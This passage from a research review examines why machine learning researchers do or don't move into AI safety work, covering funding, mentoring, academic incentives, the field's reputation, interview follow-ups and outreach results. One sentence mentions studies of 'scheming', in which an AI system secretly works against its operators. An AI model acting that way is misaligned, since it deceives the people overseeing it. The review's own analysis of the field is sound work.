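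Some insiders thought the field had plenty of money. JJ Hepburn of AI Safety Support suspected money was not what kept safety organisations small. One anonymous contributor calculated that $10 billion would pay for 166,666 years of work at $60,000 a year, while the field was getting perhaps 200 years of work annually. Shimi said there was lots of money for safety research but not enough places to do it.

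These views are compatible, because a field can have plenty of money while an individual can't count on any of it. Suppose an engineer who earns $200,000 a year takes a one-year grant of $60,000, giving up $140,000. If she also has a 50% chance of finding no safety post afterwards, and would then need six months to find a job like her old one, her expected loss rises by $50,000. A larger grant would reduce the first loss, but only a reasonably certain post at the end, or an employer willing to take her back, would remove the second.

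Vetting was another obstacle. Hepburn said that reviewers worry more about funding the wrong person than about missing a good one, because they have to justify their decisions. Assessing people properly takes a lot of time, so an applicant might get only one chance. He knew of people who had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants in this area, heard nothing about why they failed and decided not to apply again. He also said that early failures add up, because someone who ranks 53rd for a programme with 50 places looks weaker to the next programme too, although there may be almost no difference between 53rd and 50th.

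Supervision was also scarce. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentored 14 people from the Cambridge course for half an hour a week each, then kept half of them for a second stage and doubled their time. Each stage took seven hours a week from a researcher whose own work the field also needed. He thought people couldn't learn the subject from reading alone, because they needed to question someone who already understood it.

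### Posts and hiring since 2021

Evidence from 2025 suggests that a long track record matters less to employers than some newcomers feared. *Survey results* (2025), by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes what AI safety organisations said they want in a hire. It concludes that people don't need ten or more years of experience or a niche skill set to contribute, and that they often just need initiative and a willingness to learn. The 80,000 Hours job board listed more than 300 AI safety roles at the time.

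This is the employers' view, passed on by an organisation that encourages people to apply for these jobs. An employer can be sincerely open to beginners and still reject nearly all of them because it has few places. Whether 300 roles is a lot depends on how many people want them. About 13% of Gates's interviewees were interested in alignment work but not yet doing it. The same share of the 18,459 conference authors that AI Impacts emailed in 2023 would be roughly 2,500 people, or about eight for each role. This comparison is rough, because many of them would not want to change jobs and many of the roles are probably in policy or administration. But it suggests that a modest rise in the number of researchers acting on their interest could fill the available posts quickly.

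The 80,000 Hours survey also can't show whether individuals still have trouble winning grants or finding mentors, so the complaints from 2021 are best read as describing that year. The field was tiny then. Conference papers on safety have since become far more common, so more people should now be able to supervise.

### Does academia punish safety research?

Commentators on AI safety often argue that universities push researchers towards the wrong problems. One commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that because academics have to publish papers, they study what they can do with current systems, avoid uncertain work on future ones, and choose problems they can solve fairly quickly. The commenter concluded that they therefore neglect the central difficulties of alignment, which may take years to yield a paper.

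The post's author replied that universities demand well-defined problems and concrete solutions, and that safety research needs both. The author conceded that some people would chase papers instead of the real goal, but thought this better than a field that could hardly measure its progress. Another commenter thought that the best place depended on the project and the person, and that a university suits someone who is already a professor, for instance, but not someone without the right credentials. The same commenter doubted that endowing a chair in AGI safety would change much, because the university would probably let its professors carry on as before and add "AGI safety" to press releases and CVs.

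None of these people was explaining why they personally had avoided safety research, so their comments are arguments about incentives and can't show how many researchers respond to those incentives. The claim that academia punishes safety work could also mean either that such work is hard to publish at all or that researchers can publish only the kinds that produce quick results.

The growth in safety papers is evidence against the idea that such work is hard to publish at all, but it does not show that reviewers treat safety papers the same as others, because the conference count leaves out rejected papers. ICLR makes its rejected submissions public, so a researcher could compare acceptance rates for safety papers and other papers in the same area.

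The numbers better fit the narrower claim that career pressure affects which safety topics researchers choose. The largest safety topics at the conferences were interpretability and alignment training, and researchers can study both on existing models and get results within months. But researchers without career pressure might choose the same topics, since it is easier to learn from experiments on systems that exist.

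Duvenaud's account partly supports both positions. He was able to publish alignment papers as an academic, but they were the kind of small result that critics of academia complain about. Publishing pressure probably didn't hold him back, though, because he had no better approach in mind.

Tenure, a permanent academic post, should in principle free professors from this pressure, but their students still need papers to get their first jobs. A professor who wants to spend four years on a hard alignment question may therefore hesitate to give it to a student, and work on it alone or not at all. If this happens often, even professors with complete freedom would supervise mostly short projects. Nobody in these surveys and interviews describes such a case, but a future study of faculty could examine this.

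### Which obstacles matter most to whom?

The studies only partly show how career and funding worries rank against other considerations. In the AI Safety Support results, people in industry were more interested in jobs than academics were, but the results don't show whether jobs were the top interest of either group. Gates's older interviewees were no more interested in alignment than the younger ones, which suggests that job security was not decisive, but only five interviewees were full or associate professors.

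| Group | Main evidence | What probably comes first | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD students | 38 of Gates's interviewees; the academics in the AI Safety Support survey, some of whom were probably students | Existing interests, then knowing what to work on | How often a supervisor or a grant prevents a change of topic |
| Faculty | 15 of Gates's interviewees, from assistant to full professor; Duvenaud's account | No ranking possible | Whether tenure makes a difference |
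| Industry researchers | 21 of Gates's interviewees; the industry group in the AI Safety Support survey | For people already keen to switch, a paid post | How many would take a pay cut, and how large |

Money probably matters less to PhD students than interests and ideas, since changing topic need not affect their stipend. Yet career worries may keep them, more than any other group, from acting on their opinions. In the forum post's analysis of the 2022 AI Impacts data, researchers with five years of experience or less were more worried about advanced AI and more sympathetic to alignment research than their seniors. Marius Hobbhahn, a PhD student who had talked to more than 100 academics, also found that less experienced people were more sympathetic. The researchers most open to the subject therefore have the least secure jobs and the least say over their projects.

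For people in industry, which obstacle comes first depends on whether they already want to switch to safety work. Engineers who watch videos about alignment and fill in a survey about getting into the field need someone to pay them. Engineers whom Gates cold-emailed were more likely to say that the problem belonged to someone else, and a vacancy would not have changed their minds. The same may be true of faculty, but the interviews included too few professors to tell whether they would put grants, students or their own curiosity first.

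## Does the reputation of safety research put researchers off?

Some career worries are about what colleagues will think. An assistant professor might accept the alignment argument and have a good experiment in mind, with the money to run it. But if the people who review her papers and vote on her promotion think the subject is science fiction, she has a reason to work on something else.

A bad reputation can also put off researchers who don't care about their own standing. Researchers don't have time to check every argument in a neighbouring field, so they judge it partly by who works in it, where they publish and who pays them. Someone who hears that AI safety is part of effective altruism, and that its results appear on an internet forum, may decide that the work is unscientific without reading any of it.

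Gates's interviewees in 2022 did not give reputation as a main reason for declining alignment work. This is weak evidence that reputation didn't matter. Most of them had never heard of AI alignment before the interview, so it had no reputation with them. Anyone who did think the field disreputable may have been reluctant to say so to an interviewer who had just spent half an hour presenting its arguments.

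### Which safety texts researchers liked

Gates also tested how researchers react to the field's own introductory materials in a small pilot study with Collin Burns, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* They paid randomly chosen authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR 2021 to go through eight texts and talks as part of a larger survey. Everyone went through the items in the same order, and the organisers estimated that this would take about three and a half hours. Between 28 and 30 people rated each item from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

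| Overall preference | Author | Text or talk | Place in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | Blog posts on how AI changes in kind as systems grow | 2nd |
| 2 | Vael Gates | Talk on what the interviewed researchers thought | 6th |
| 3 | Sam Bowman | Essay urging language researchers to engage with safety | 1st, with Russell |
| 4 | John Schulman | Replies to frequent arguments about alignment | 7th |
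| 5 | Stuart Russell | Short 2014 essay on the risk | 1st, with Bowman |
| 6 | Paul Christiano | Talk on current alignment research | 5th |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | Essay on why alignment could be hard with deep learning | 4th |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | Talk on existential risk from AI that seeks power | 3rd |

Gates and Burns concluded that machine learning researchers prefer technical material that other machine learning researchers have written for them. The last three items in the table are popular among effective altruists, and Gates and Burns think highly of them too. In written comments, participants repeatedly said that they wanted to hear from AI researchers and disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fears or existential risk. They also asked for empirical evidence, and for authors to be "realistic" and not "speculative".

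Differences between neighbouring items in the ranking mean little with so few participants. When participants rated how much they liked each item, Steinhardt averaged 5.7 and Gates 5.4. One reader calculated that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 29% of the time if the two were equally popular. That calculation treats the ratings as coming from two different groups, but the same people rated both items, so a test that accounted for this might give a different figure. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is probably more reliable, though Gates and Burns did not test it.

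Reputation may have influenced the ratings, because participants could see who wrote each piece. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the study argued that the same claim seems deep coming from someone you respect and "speculative" coming from a stranger. The commenter proposed repeating the study with the names swapped, for example by putting a famous machine learning researcher's name on Cotra's essay. Gates agreed that status probably mattered a good deal, but did not expect to have the time or money to test it.

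The table gives this explanation mixed support. Gates is not an AI researcher and came second, while Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI, came sixth. Participants found Cotra's essay about as informative as Russell's, but it ranked lower because they liked it less and agreed with it less. If they had dismissed Cotra as an outsider with nothing to teach them, they would presumably have rated the essay less informative too.

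Other commenters thought the ratings depended more on what each piece said than on who wrote it. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so a sceptic can enjoy them without conceding anything. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read them and carry on as before. Carlsmith argues at length for the most alarming conclusion of the eight, and came last. Gates's talk is harder to explain this way, since nearly all of it is about alignment and existential risk. But it reports the views of researchers much like the participants, who probably also knew that Gates was running the survey. Gates doubted that knowing this had improved the talk's rating much, because participants criticised the talk and other parts of the survey quite freely.

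The fixed order is a further complication. Participants watched Carlsmith's talk on catastrophe straight after reading Steinhardt, and they might have received it better after Christiano's overview of practical research. Gates and Burns could have measured this by randomizing the order for each participant.

The study is good evidence that some of the field's favourite introductions make a poor impression on machine learning researchers, but a low rating doesn't show that a text put anyone off alignment research. A researcher who finds Carlsmith too philosophical might still be willing to work on alignment. The published ratings also do not include how far each text changed people's minds. Several readers thought this would have been a more useful question.

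### Were "safety" and "alignment" toxic words?

*Pragmatic AI Safety* is a 2022 series of posts by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and a co-author. It includes the essay on the machine learning field that Gates recommended. Hendrycks and his co-author wrote there that safety and value alignment were "generally toxic words", and that researchers often derided talk of superintelligence as "not serious" or "science fiction". They added that "safety" was becoming more acceptable because people respected reliability and adversarial robustness and associated the word with them.

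They blamed this partly on the field's history, which they compared to nuclear fusion's long record of overpromising. Earlier researchers had promised general AI and failed to deliver, and after funding and interest collapsed, talking about it at all became embarrassing. They also blamed safety researchers, who in their opinion had made themselves fairly unlikable by producing few good papers and many complaints.

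Hendrycks had already written for this audience. In 2021, he published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* as an academic paper with Nicholas Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt. The fifth post of *Pragmatic AI Safety* explains that much of the paper's audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, and revisits many of the same research areas from that perspective. The cautious approach seems to work on readers, since Schulman and Steinhardt also wrote two of the better-liked texts in Gates and Burns's study. But a newcomer could read the paper without learning the main reason some people think the problems are urgent.

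A reader objected that the claim about toxic words seemed to conflict with the 2016 AI Impacts survey, in which many respondents agreed that Russell's argument pointed at an important problem. The reader asked whether opinion had changed since, or whether respondents had simply been inclined to agree with the survey's questions. The co-author answered that the claim came mainly from Hendrycks's experience in the field, and that surveys don't always show how people feel about a research area or the people in it. People can also call a problem important without thinking that anyone should work on it now, and more than 60% of the 2016 respondents gave this one a low priority.

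The co-author is right that the survey didn't ask about reputation, and someone can think that alignment matters but that most of the people working on it are cranks. But personal experience is also a poor guide to how common an attitude is. Hendrycks was a safety researcher talking to colleagues about safety, and a colleague who laughs at the idea is easier to remember than several who find it mildly interesting.

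The survey answers and Hendrycks's impression could also both be accurate if researchers are more sceptical in public than in private. Researchers may play down their concern at a conference because they expect others to laugh, but they have no such worry when filling in an anonymous form. If enough of them do this, safety research can seem disreputable even though few people think badly of it. A survey could test this by asking researchers for their own opinion of safety research and their guess at their colleagues' average opinion. If the guesses were much less favourable than the opinions, the stigma would largely be a misunderstanding, and publishing the result might help reduce it.

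An experiment could test whether the label "AI safety" puts researchers off. Researchers would rate an abstract and say whether they would encourage a student to work on the project. A random half would see the abstract described as AI safety, and the rest would see it described as reliability research. Varying the listed affiliation between a university and a nonprofit with effective altruist funding would show how much a link to effective altruism matters, separately from the label.

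### Separate institutions

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, by the journalist Celia Ford in Transformer, argues that safety researchers have cut themselves off from the rest of science. Transformer covers AI, and its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the most prominent funder linked to effective altruism. Ford quotes David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, who says that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their attitude to the "suspicion you have about someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

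Much of the field's work happens outside universities, partly because academic groups can't afford to train the largest models and companies keep the best ones closed. Krueger told Transformer that without access to these models, people feel their work is less relevant. Some company employees say they have little more access than academics do, but the impression that they have much more persists.

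Some safety researchers also avoid academic venues because publishing there is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who talked to more than 100 academics about safety and now runs Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center pointed out that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. Such people often post their results on LessWrong, where they get detailed comments within days. But the forum also hosts posts on transhumanism and "techno-eugenics", and Krueger has written that the forum leads some established academics to think its users are very confident and know very little.

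This arrangement can keep a bad reputation going. Academics distrust work that no outside reviewer has checked, and safety researchers who feel unwelcome at conferences have less reason to submit to them. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside academia gave him for not publishing in the usual places: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or they were too busy and nobody wanted to. None of these reasons is about feeling unwelcome, so the separation seems to come at least partly from safety researchers themselves.

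Some of the distrust is about quality. Ford reports that natural language processing researchers are frustrated with the many newcomers to interpretability, who they say "don't meaningfully engage" with mainstream academic venues and so tend to "reinvent" existing methods. Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its operators, with attempts to teach apes language about 50 years ago. They warned that a small, close-knit set of authors who already expect dangerous AI may read too much into what their systems do. These critics take the risk seriously but want stricter methods.

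The funding of safety research also invites suspicion. Coefficient Giving has spent more than $205 million on work related to transformative AI since January 2024, and Transformer describes funders, researchers and company staff who share offices, friends and partners. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which covered criticism of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, mentioned that AI Impacts had received money from Effective Altruism Funds. One critic in the article, van Erven, called the survey's scenarios "vague, hyped-up notions" that distract from more urgent problems. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was worth finding out whether most researchers thought existential risk was a concern. Even researchers who hear both sides may prefer to work on a topic whose funding is not questioned.

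Readers of the article disagreed about how much of this still holds. One Transformer commenter thought most of the criticism was a few years out of date, since training programmes now recruit well beyond effective altruism. Another wrote that most participants in MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, publish at a main conference. The same commenter said that the UK's AI Security Institute had offered £15 million in grants to attract academics and received twice as many proposals worth funding as it could afford. Others replied that academia is just as insular, or that any fast-moving field needs a closed circle. But one person who runs a safety programme agreed with Ford that the field hurries and doesn't check its assumptions carefully enough.

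Most of the 2026 safety papers in the conference count came from outside the circle Ford describes, which supports the readers who thought the picture was dated. But the count leaves out the specialists' forum posts, so it can't show whether they have become less insular.

### From mockery to a respectable topic

Krueger's *Diary of a "Doomer"* is a longer account of how the field's standing changed, covering more than twelve years of arguing with colleagues about AI risk. When he began a master's degree in Montreal in 2013, deep learning was unfashionable, and talk of AI taking over was "way more fringe". He found that most of the experts hadn't thought about the risk of extinction. He had expected them either to have good reasons for not worrying about it or to be looking forward to AI replacing humanity.

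Researchers at first openly mocked AI safety, but later showed polite interest. Andrew Ng, a prominent researcher, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, went from something like "this is nonsense" to thinking that a few people should probably study it, though other problems were more pressing. Krueger says some hostility remains.

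According to Krueger, the larger change came with language models from about 2020, when companies needed methods to make these models do what users asked and alignment became a normal technical topic. He recalls a period when students wanted to work on it and their professors told them it was a waste of time. Of these accounts, this comes closest to direct evidence that the field's low standing kept people out. Even a student who was convinced of the risk and had a project ready may have needed the approval of a professor who thought little of the field.

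Alignment became respectable before the fear of extinction did. Krueger says the usual attitude in those years was that there was an alignment problem but that it was not an existential risk. From 2021, and more in 2022, professors began to tell him that they were seriously worried about extinction, though some hinted at the subject first to see how he would react. An academic who works on alignment today probably risks little by saying so, but she may still hesitate to tell a hiring committee that she does it to prevent human extinction.

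Krueger's account is one person's memory, and he has worried about AI risk throughout. He is also one of the main sources for Ford's article, so the two accounts are not independent. Hendrycks and Hobbhahn are safety researchers too. Most of the testimony about how outsiders see the field therefore comes from insiders, who had reason to notice hostility and may since have enjoyed being proved right. Saphra's remark about religion is useful partly because she works in mainstream academic research.

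No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured the reputation of safety research directly. The closest is Field's 2025 survey, in which 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. The figure is low, but the safety researchers in Field's small sample will have pulled it down a little, and a researcher could disagree with the statement and still think less of a colleague who took up alignment.

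Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers. When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% gave an answer about existential risk. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results, since people who name misinformation as their biggest worry may also worry about extinction, but it suggests that someone who works mainly on existential risk still has unusual priorities among their peers. By contrast, in interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Many of them worked at the companies building the most advanced systems, where talking about such risks may be more acceptable than in an ordinary computer science department.

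## What leads researchers and students to take up safety work?

Researchers who told Gates they were interested in alignment work were no more likely than others to act on it. In the five to six months after the 2022 interviews, 12 researchers took some new action at work because of the conversation, and none of them had expressed interest in working on alignment. The interview was more likely to affect researchers who were new to the subject or said they had changed their minds. Evidence about people who tried to move into safety comes mainly from interviews with career changers in 2026 and from Arkose, an organisation that Gates founded to advise machine learning professionals.

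### What the interviews led to

On 29 July 2022, Gates emailed the 86 people who had taken part in the academic study and asked two yes-or-no questions: whether the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 12 (15%) reported a new action. Even if the four who did not reply had all answered no, the shares would be 49% and 14%.

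These are high figures for one conversation with a stranger, but they are hard to interpret because Gates doesn't know what most of the new actions were. Some people who answered no added comments about projects or decisions, so they seem to have taken "new action" to mean something fairly substantial.

Published percentages and correlations are enough to work out how many people in each group acted.

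| Answer about alignment work in the interview | Replied to the follow-up | Reported a new action |
|---|---|---|
| No | 28 | 7 (25%) |
| Interested, with a "but" | 11 | 0 |
| Already working on long-term safety | 2 | 0 |
| No usable answer | 41 | 5 (12%) |

A recruiter who followed up only with the interested people would have missed everyone who acted. But there were only 11 interested people, and if such people acted at the average rate of 15%, there would be about a one-in-six chance that none of the 11 did. If a third of interested people normally acted within six months, that chance would be only about 1%. Stated interest might therefore be unrelated to action, or slightly related in either direction, but it was almost certainly not a strong sign that someone would act.

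The interview affected the beliefs of interested people about as often as those of people who said no, so the interested people had not simply forgotten the conversation. But it had not given most of them what they said they would need first, such as a specific research question. The wording of the follow-up may also have missed some people who acted, since someone who was already planning to read about alignment, and then did so, could truthfully say that the interview had not caused it.

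Of the 50 people who had not heard of AI alignment before the interview, 10 reported a new action, compared with one of the 31 who had. Chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 3% of the time. An introduction may have the most effect on people who have never had one. The gap also suggests that a second conversation with the same researchers would have less effect than the first.

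Agreement with Gates's arguments was a much less consistent sign that someone would take action. Nine of the 47 people who had accepted the alignment argument reported a new action, compared with two of the 33 who had not. The pattern was reversed for the instrumental incentives argument, where five of the 46 who had accepted it reported a new action, compared with seven of the other 36. Gates concluded that neither people's sympathy for the arguments nor their forecasts for advanced AI could predict whether a conversation would have an effect months later.

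Marius Hobbhahn's *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* describes academics as increasingly open to arguments about the risks of advanced AI. But Hobbhahn guessed that fewer than one in ten meaningfully changed what they did afterwards, although this was more than he had expected. Gates's 15% is a little higher, but it includes any new action, not just meaningful ones.

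### Did changes of mind last?

Near the end of some interviews, Gates also asked whether the person had changed their mind about anything. Of the 58 people who gave some response, 24 (41%) said yes, 22 said no and 12 were ambiguous. The 41% is probably too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they seemed frustrated. If no one without a response had changed their mind, the share would be 25%.

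People who said they had changed their minds were much more likely to report a lasting effect on their beliefs months later. Among the 50 people who answered both questions, 18 of the 23 who had changed their minds reported a lasting effect, compared with eight of the 27 others (a correlation of 0.49).

The question is less useful for predicting who will act. Among the people who said they had not changed their minds, 19 answered the follow-up and none reported a new action, compared with about three expected at the average rate. But the overall correlation between changing one's mind and acting was only 0.15. A "no" is therefore a fairly good sign that nothing will come of the conversation, while people who answer "yes" are mostly just likely to still be thinking about it.

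Gates did not ask which way people's beliefs had moved, so a researcher who came away finding the case for worrying about AI weaker could have answered yes to both questions. People who did not accept the alignment argument were more likely to report a lasting effect (21 of 35) than people who did (21 of 47). Gates's team took this as a sign that unconvinced people still found the discussion interesting. Some may also have become more confident in their objections after defending them for an hour.

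Natural language processing researchers, who had shown the most interest in alignment work, were less likely than others to say they had changed their minds (correlation of −0.31). Gates wondered whether a conversation about AI safety is less likely to change the minds of people who already know something about it, but thought the pattern could easily be spurious.

### Who was more open to the arguments?

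Academics at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both of Gates's arguments. Among 67 academics, the correlation between acceptance and university rank was −0.37, which is negative because the best university has the lowest number. This was the strongest link the team found between acceptance and anything in a person's background, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Those at higher-ranked universities were also more likely to expect advanced AI at some point, with a correlation of −0.27.

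These correlations use rankings of whole universities, so a university with an excellent computer science department but a weak overall reputation counts as low-ranked. The result may therefore have more to do with the kind of people prestigious universities attract than with the quality of their AI research. Gates's team also found that more accomplished researchers, as measured by h-index, were more likely to accept the arguments but no more likely to offer to work on the problem.

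The much larger 2022 AI Impacts survey offers other clues. Ash, who wrote *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, broke the answers down by respondents' backgrounds. Besides the early-career researchers, two groups stood out:

- Researchers who took their first degree in North America thought it more likely that machines able to outperform people at every task would turn out extremely badly, compared with those who studied in Europe or Asia.
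- The more that researchers had thought about such machines, or about their effects on society, the more they wanted society to prioritise safety research and the higher they put the existential risk.

Neither pattern concerns willingness to do safety work. The result for North American graduates is also hard to interpret, because people who studied there may have met the arguments earlier, speak the language used in most of the debate, or have friends in AI risk organisations. Comparing people from different continents who had thought about the subject equally often would help separate exposure from other differences.

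It is unclear whether prior thought leads to concern or concern leads people to think more, as with the link Field found between familiarity and concern. Gates's follow-up partly avoids this problem because it recorded what people knew before the interview and what they did after it.

In the surveys, people who had already thought about advanced AI were more concerned, but in the follow-up, people who had never heard of alignment were more likely to act after the interview. Both findings can be true because people who have read about the risk for years may be worried but have already decided what to do about it. Newcomers may be less worried on average but more likely to still be undecided.

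The evidence on age also conflicts. Early-career researchers were more concerned in the AI Impacts data, but Gates found little relationship with age, and the people who rejected the arguments were perhaps a couple of years younger than those who accepted them. Gates's interviewees were mostly young, so the interviews were a poor test of how students differ from senior researchers.

Four of the seven computational neuroscientists and biologists who replied to the follow-up reported a new action, making up a third of the 12 people who did. This was surprising because they had been no more likely than average to accept the arguments, but with so few people and so many comparisons, the result could well be due to chance. Gates planned to approach more researchers in reinforcement learning and inference, who were relatively sympathetic to the arguments, and fewer in computer vision and optimisation.

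### Are academics or people in industry more receptive?

In Gates's interviews, academics were slightly more likely than people in industry to accept both arguments, but the gap was small enough to be chance. Similarly, in Field's survey, people in industry were somewhat more likely than academics to say that people overstate the risks.

Two summaries of the AI Impacts data disagree. According to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, academics were significantly more concerned about existential risk, while people in industry were significantly more concerned that humans would be unable to control AI. Gates, drawing on that post, wrote that industry was more worried on both points. Gates had not checked the post's results independently, so at least one summary probably contains a mistake. Anyone could settle this with the anonymised answers AI Impacts released.

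The post's version is possible, though a little odd. AI Impacts asked one question about AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and another about this happening because people could not control AI. Academics could be more worried overall and less worried about control only if they thought other causes, such as deliberate misuse, were more likely than people in industry did.

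The safest reading is that a person's sector says little about how they will respond to arguments for AI safety.

### Experienced professionals who tried to move into AI safety

By 2026, far more people were trying to enter the field. *AI safety is maturing*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, described how organisations in the field hire operations staff, managers and other non-researchers. The article attracted volunteers for a second set of interviews, with 18 experienced professionals making substantial efforts to join AI safety and 7 organisation leaders or recruitment specialists.

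The professionals averaged 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, policy, law, healthcare and education. Few resembled the conference authors in Gates's study, so their accounts are better evidence about motivation and hiring than about machine learning research. Most also came forward after reading an article about a broken hiring system, and the article probably attracted people who had struggled with that system.

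Their motives were concern about catastrophic risk, a wish to use their experience on an important problem, and a sense of responsibility. Some linked this responsibility to having children, reaching a mature stage of their careers or working close to the technology. Several of Gates's interviewees had also accepted that the risk was serious but had not looked for a way to help. The interviewers suggested that public discussion of AI risk was reaching new people just as job losses in government, nonprofits and technology companies left experienced workers looking for new work.

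At least three of these professionals had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Most of the group reported spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses, fellowships, conferences and mentoring. One built tools for evaluating AI systems, unpaid, at night and at weekends, and another wrote regularly about AI safety while applying for jobs.

Thirteen of them called this the most complicated career change they had ever made. They stalled at several points:

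- **Finding the way in.** In the first article, organisations said they mostly hired through personal connections. Nine candidates in the second set of interviews did not know which qualifications or experience employers were looking for.
- **Selection.** One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total.
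- **Feedback.** Seven interviewees complained about how little unsuccessful candidates learn. Without a reason for a rejection, a candidate can't tell whether to learn a new skill, describe their experience differently or give up.
- **Money and time.** Seven reached a point where continuing no longer seemed sustainable. Three won a transition grant or a paid fellowship.

One compared the process to "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand". Five had turned to projects of their own, such as a consultancy or a new organisation, and three more were considering doing the same.

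One employer received 670 applications for a single post, and another regularly found at least 20 candidates in a round who looked qualified. Others struggled with AI-written applications, or found that people with impressive CVs did poorly in trial work. Despite the many applicants, some posts stayed open for months. The interviewers thought employers were too afraid of hiring the wrong person, and that leaving a post empty also does harm if the field expects dangerous AI soon. A small organisation may reasonably disagree, because one bad manager can do a lot of damage to a team of six.

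Several hiring staff screened candidates for familiarity with the AI safety community, for instance by asking which events they had attended. This favours people who have spent time among effective altruists or on well-known training programmes. A commenter on the article with more than 20 years in public health had heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. The commenter thought this was untrue of public health staff, who often have to act on new problems with little information.

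Researchers may find it easier to move into safety work than these professionals do. *AI safety is maturing* points out that a junior researcher can at least see the next step, in a sequence that might run from a course to a fellowship to a job. Managers and operations staff have no such sequence.

### Arkose

After the 2022 interviews, Gates advised offering researchers specific problems close to their existing work. Arkose did something similar, offering one-to-one calls to professors, PhD students, and researchers and engineers in industry, funded by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Gates led the organisation at first, and Victoria Brook took over in 2024.

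Arkose's calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and only 4% of people had more than one. The adviser introduced the catastrophic risks of AI, related safety research to the person's expertise, and suggested jobs, funding or training. Arkose could also connect people with one of 41 safety experts. 114 people set themselves goals for a later check-in.

Arkose found most of these people by email. It wrote to between 200 and 500 machine learning professionals a week, and 2.3% responded. It held 311 calls between December 2023 and June 2025. Of these, 179 came from emails to NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR authors whom it thought most likely to benefit. At that response rate, 179 calls would have taken nearly 8,000 emails. The people who accepted were therefore a small, self-selected part of a list that Arkose had already narrowed.

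The main result was that 78% of those who gave feedback straight after their first call said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% gave feedback, so if nobody else benefited, the share among everyone who had a call would be about 41%.

Most of the reported accelerations were short. Among the 86 responses Arkose had received after 161 calls, about 62% reported an acceleration of up to three months, 14% three to twelve months, and 3.5% a significant change in direction. Someone who gets involved two months sooner would presumably have got involved anyway. Helping a professor start supervising safety projects a term earlier may still be valuable, but it is a much smaller effect than persuading someone to enter the field.

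These answers also have the weakness that Gates's follow-up exposed, because people gave them just after a friendly conversation, before they had done anything. Arkose sent another form six months after each call, and had reported 12 replies by the time it had held 223 calls. Five of the 12 had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. These are impressive results for 12 people, but those who had done something were probably more likely to reply. Some of the 223 calls were also too recent for the six-month form, so the number of people who could have replied is unclear.

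Some evidence suggests that introductions to experts led to conversations. Of 14 people who answered a question about this six weeks later, nine had spoken to the expert, and all nine found the contact valuable or extremely valuable. The introductions were a cheap way to help newcomers find an experienced person to talk to.

Arkose estimated that each call cost about $1,000, or roughly $2,400 for each person who reported an acceleration, on the most cautious reading of its feedback. Whether this is good value depends on what those people do next, and Arkose had little evidence about that. It admitted that changing research direction in mid-career was "a big ask" for people who knew little about the risks, even if they were interested.

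The response rate to Arkose's outreach also fell, from 2.9% to 1.7%, after the change of director. Arkose attributed this partly to Brook's time zone, which suited American researchers less well, and partly to having already written to the people it thought most likely to be interested. If the second explanation is right, fairly few researchers would accept such a call, at least until new ones entered the field.

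Arkose closed because it ran out of money. It had applied to all the major funders of this kind of work, and several said it was close to meeting their standard. The funders gave very little explanation, and Arkose could only guess that they feared clumsy outreach might put senior researchers off. When a reader asked whether it had tracked career changes or published research, Arkose said that privacy made it hard to share individual successes.

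Some funders believe that efforts to bring people into the field are effective. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a member of the Coefficient Giving team that tries to attract people to work on global catastrophic risks, describes surveys from 2020 and 2023. The team asked a few hundred people who worked on such risks, or seemed likely to, what had influenced their careers, and concluded that earlier outreach and training had made a large difference. But the surveys mostly covered people for whom the outreach had succeeded, and would have missed a researcher who took a course and then went back to computer vision. Gates's follow-up covered nearly everyone who had the interview, whatever they did next, so its 15% figure is more trustworthy than most in this area.

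## How far can these answers be trusted?

The surveys are fairly good evidence that most AI researchers want more safety research. The 2022 interviews are weaker evidence of how many researchers would do safety research themselves and why the rest decline. The main problem with the surveys is that most people invited did not respond. In the interviews, Gates did not ask everyone the same questions, the team tagged the answers informally, and 97 people are too few for most of the comparisons.

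### Uneven questioning in the interviews

The 46 unclassified people are not a random part of the 97 interviewees, because Gates asked sceptics about alignment work less often than others and asked about it more in later interviews. Of the other 51, 16 were interested in alignment work or already doing it, and 35 said no. The share open to the work could therefore be anywhere from 16% (16 of 97), if all 46 would have said no, to 64% (62 of 97), if all of them would have been interested.

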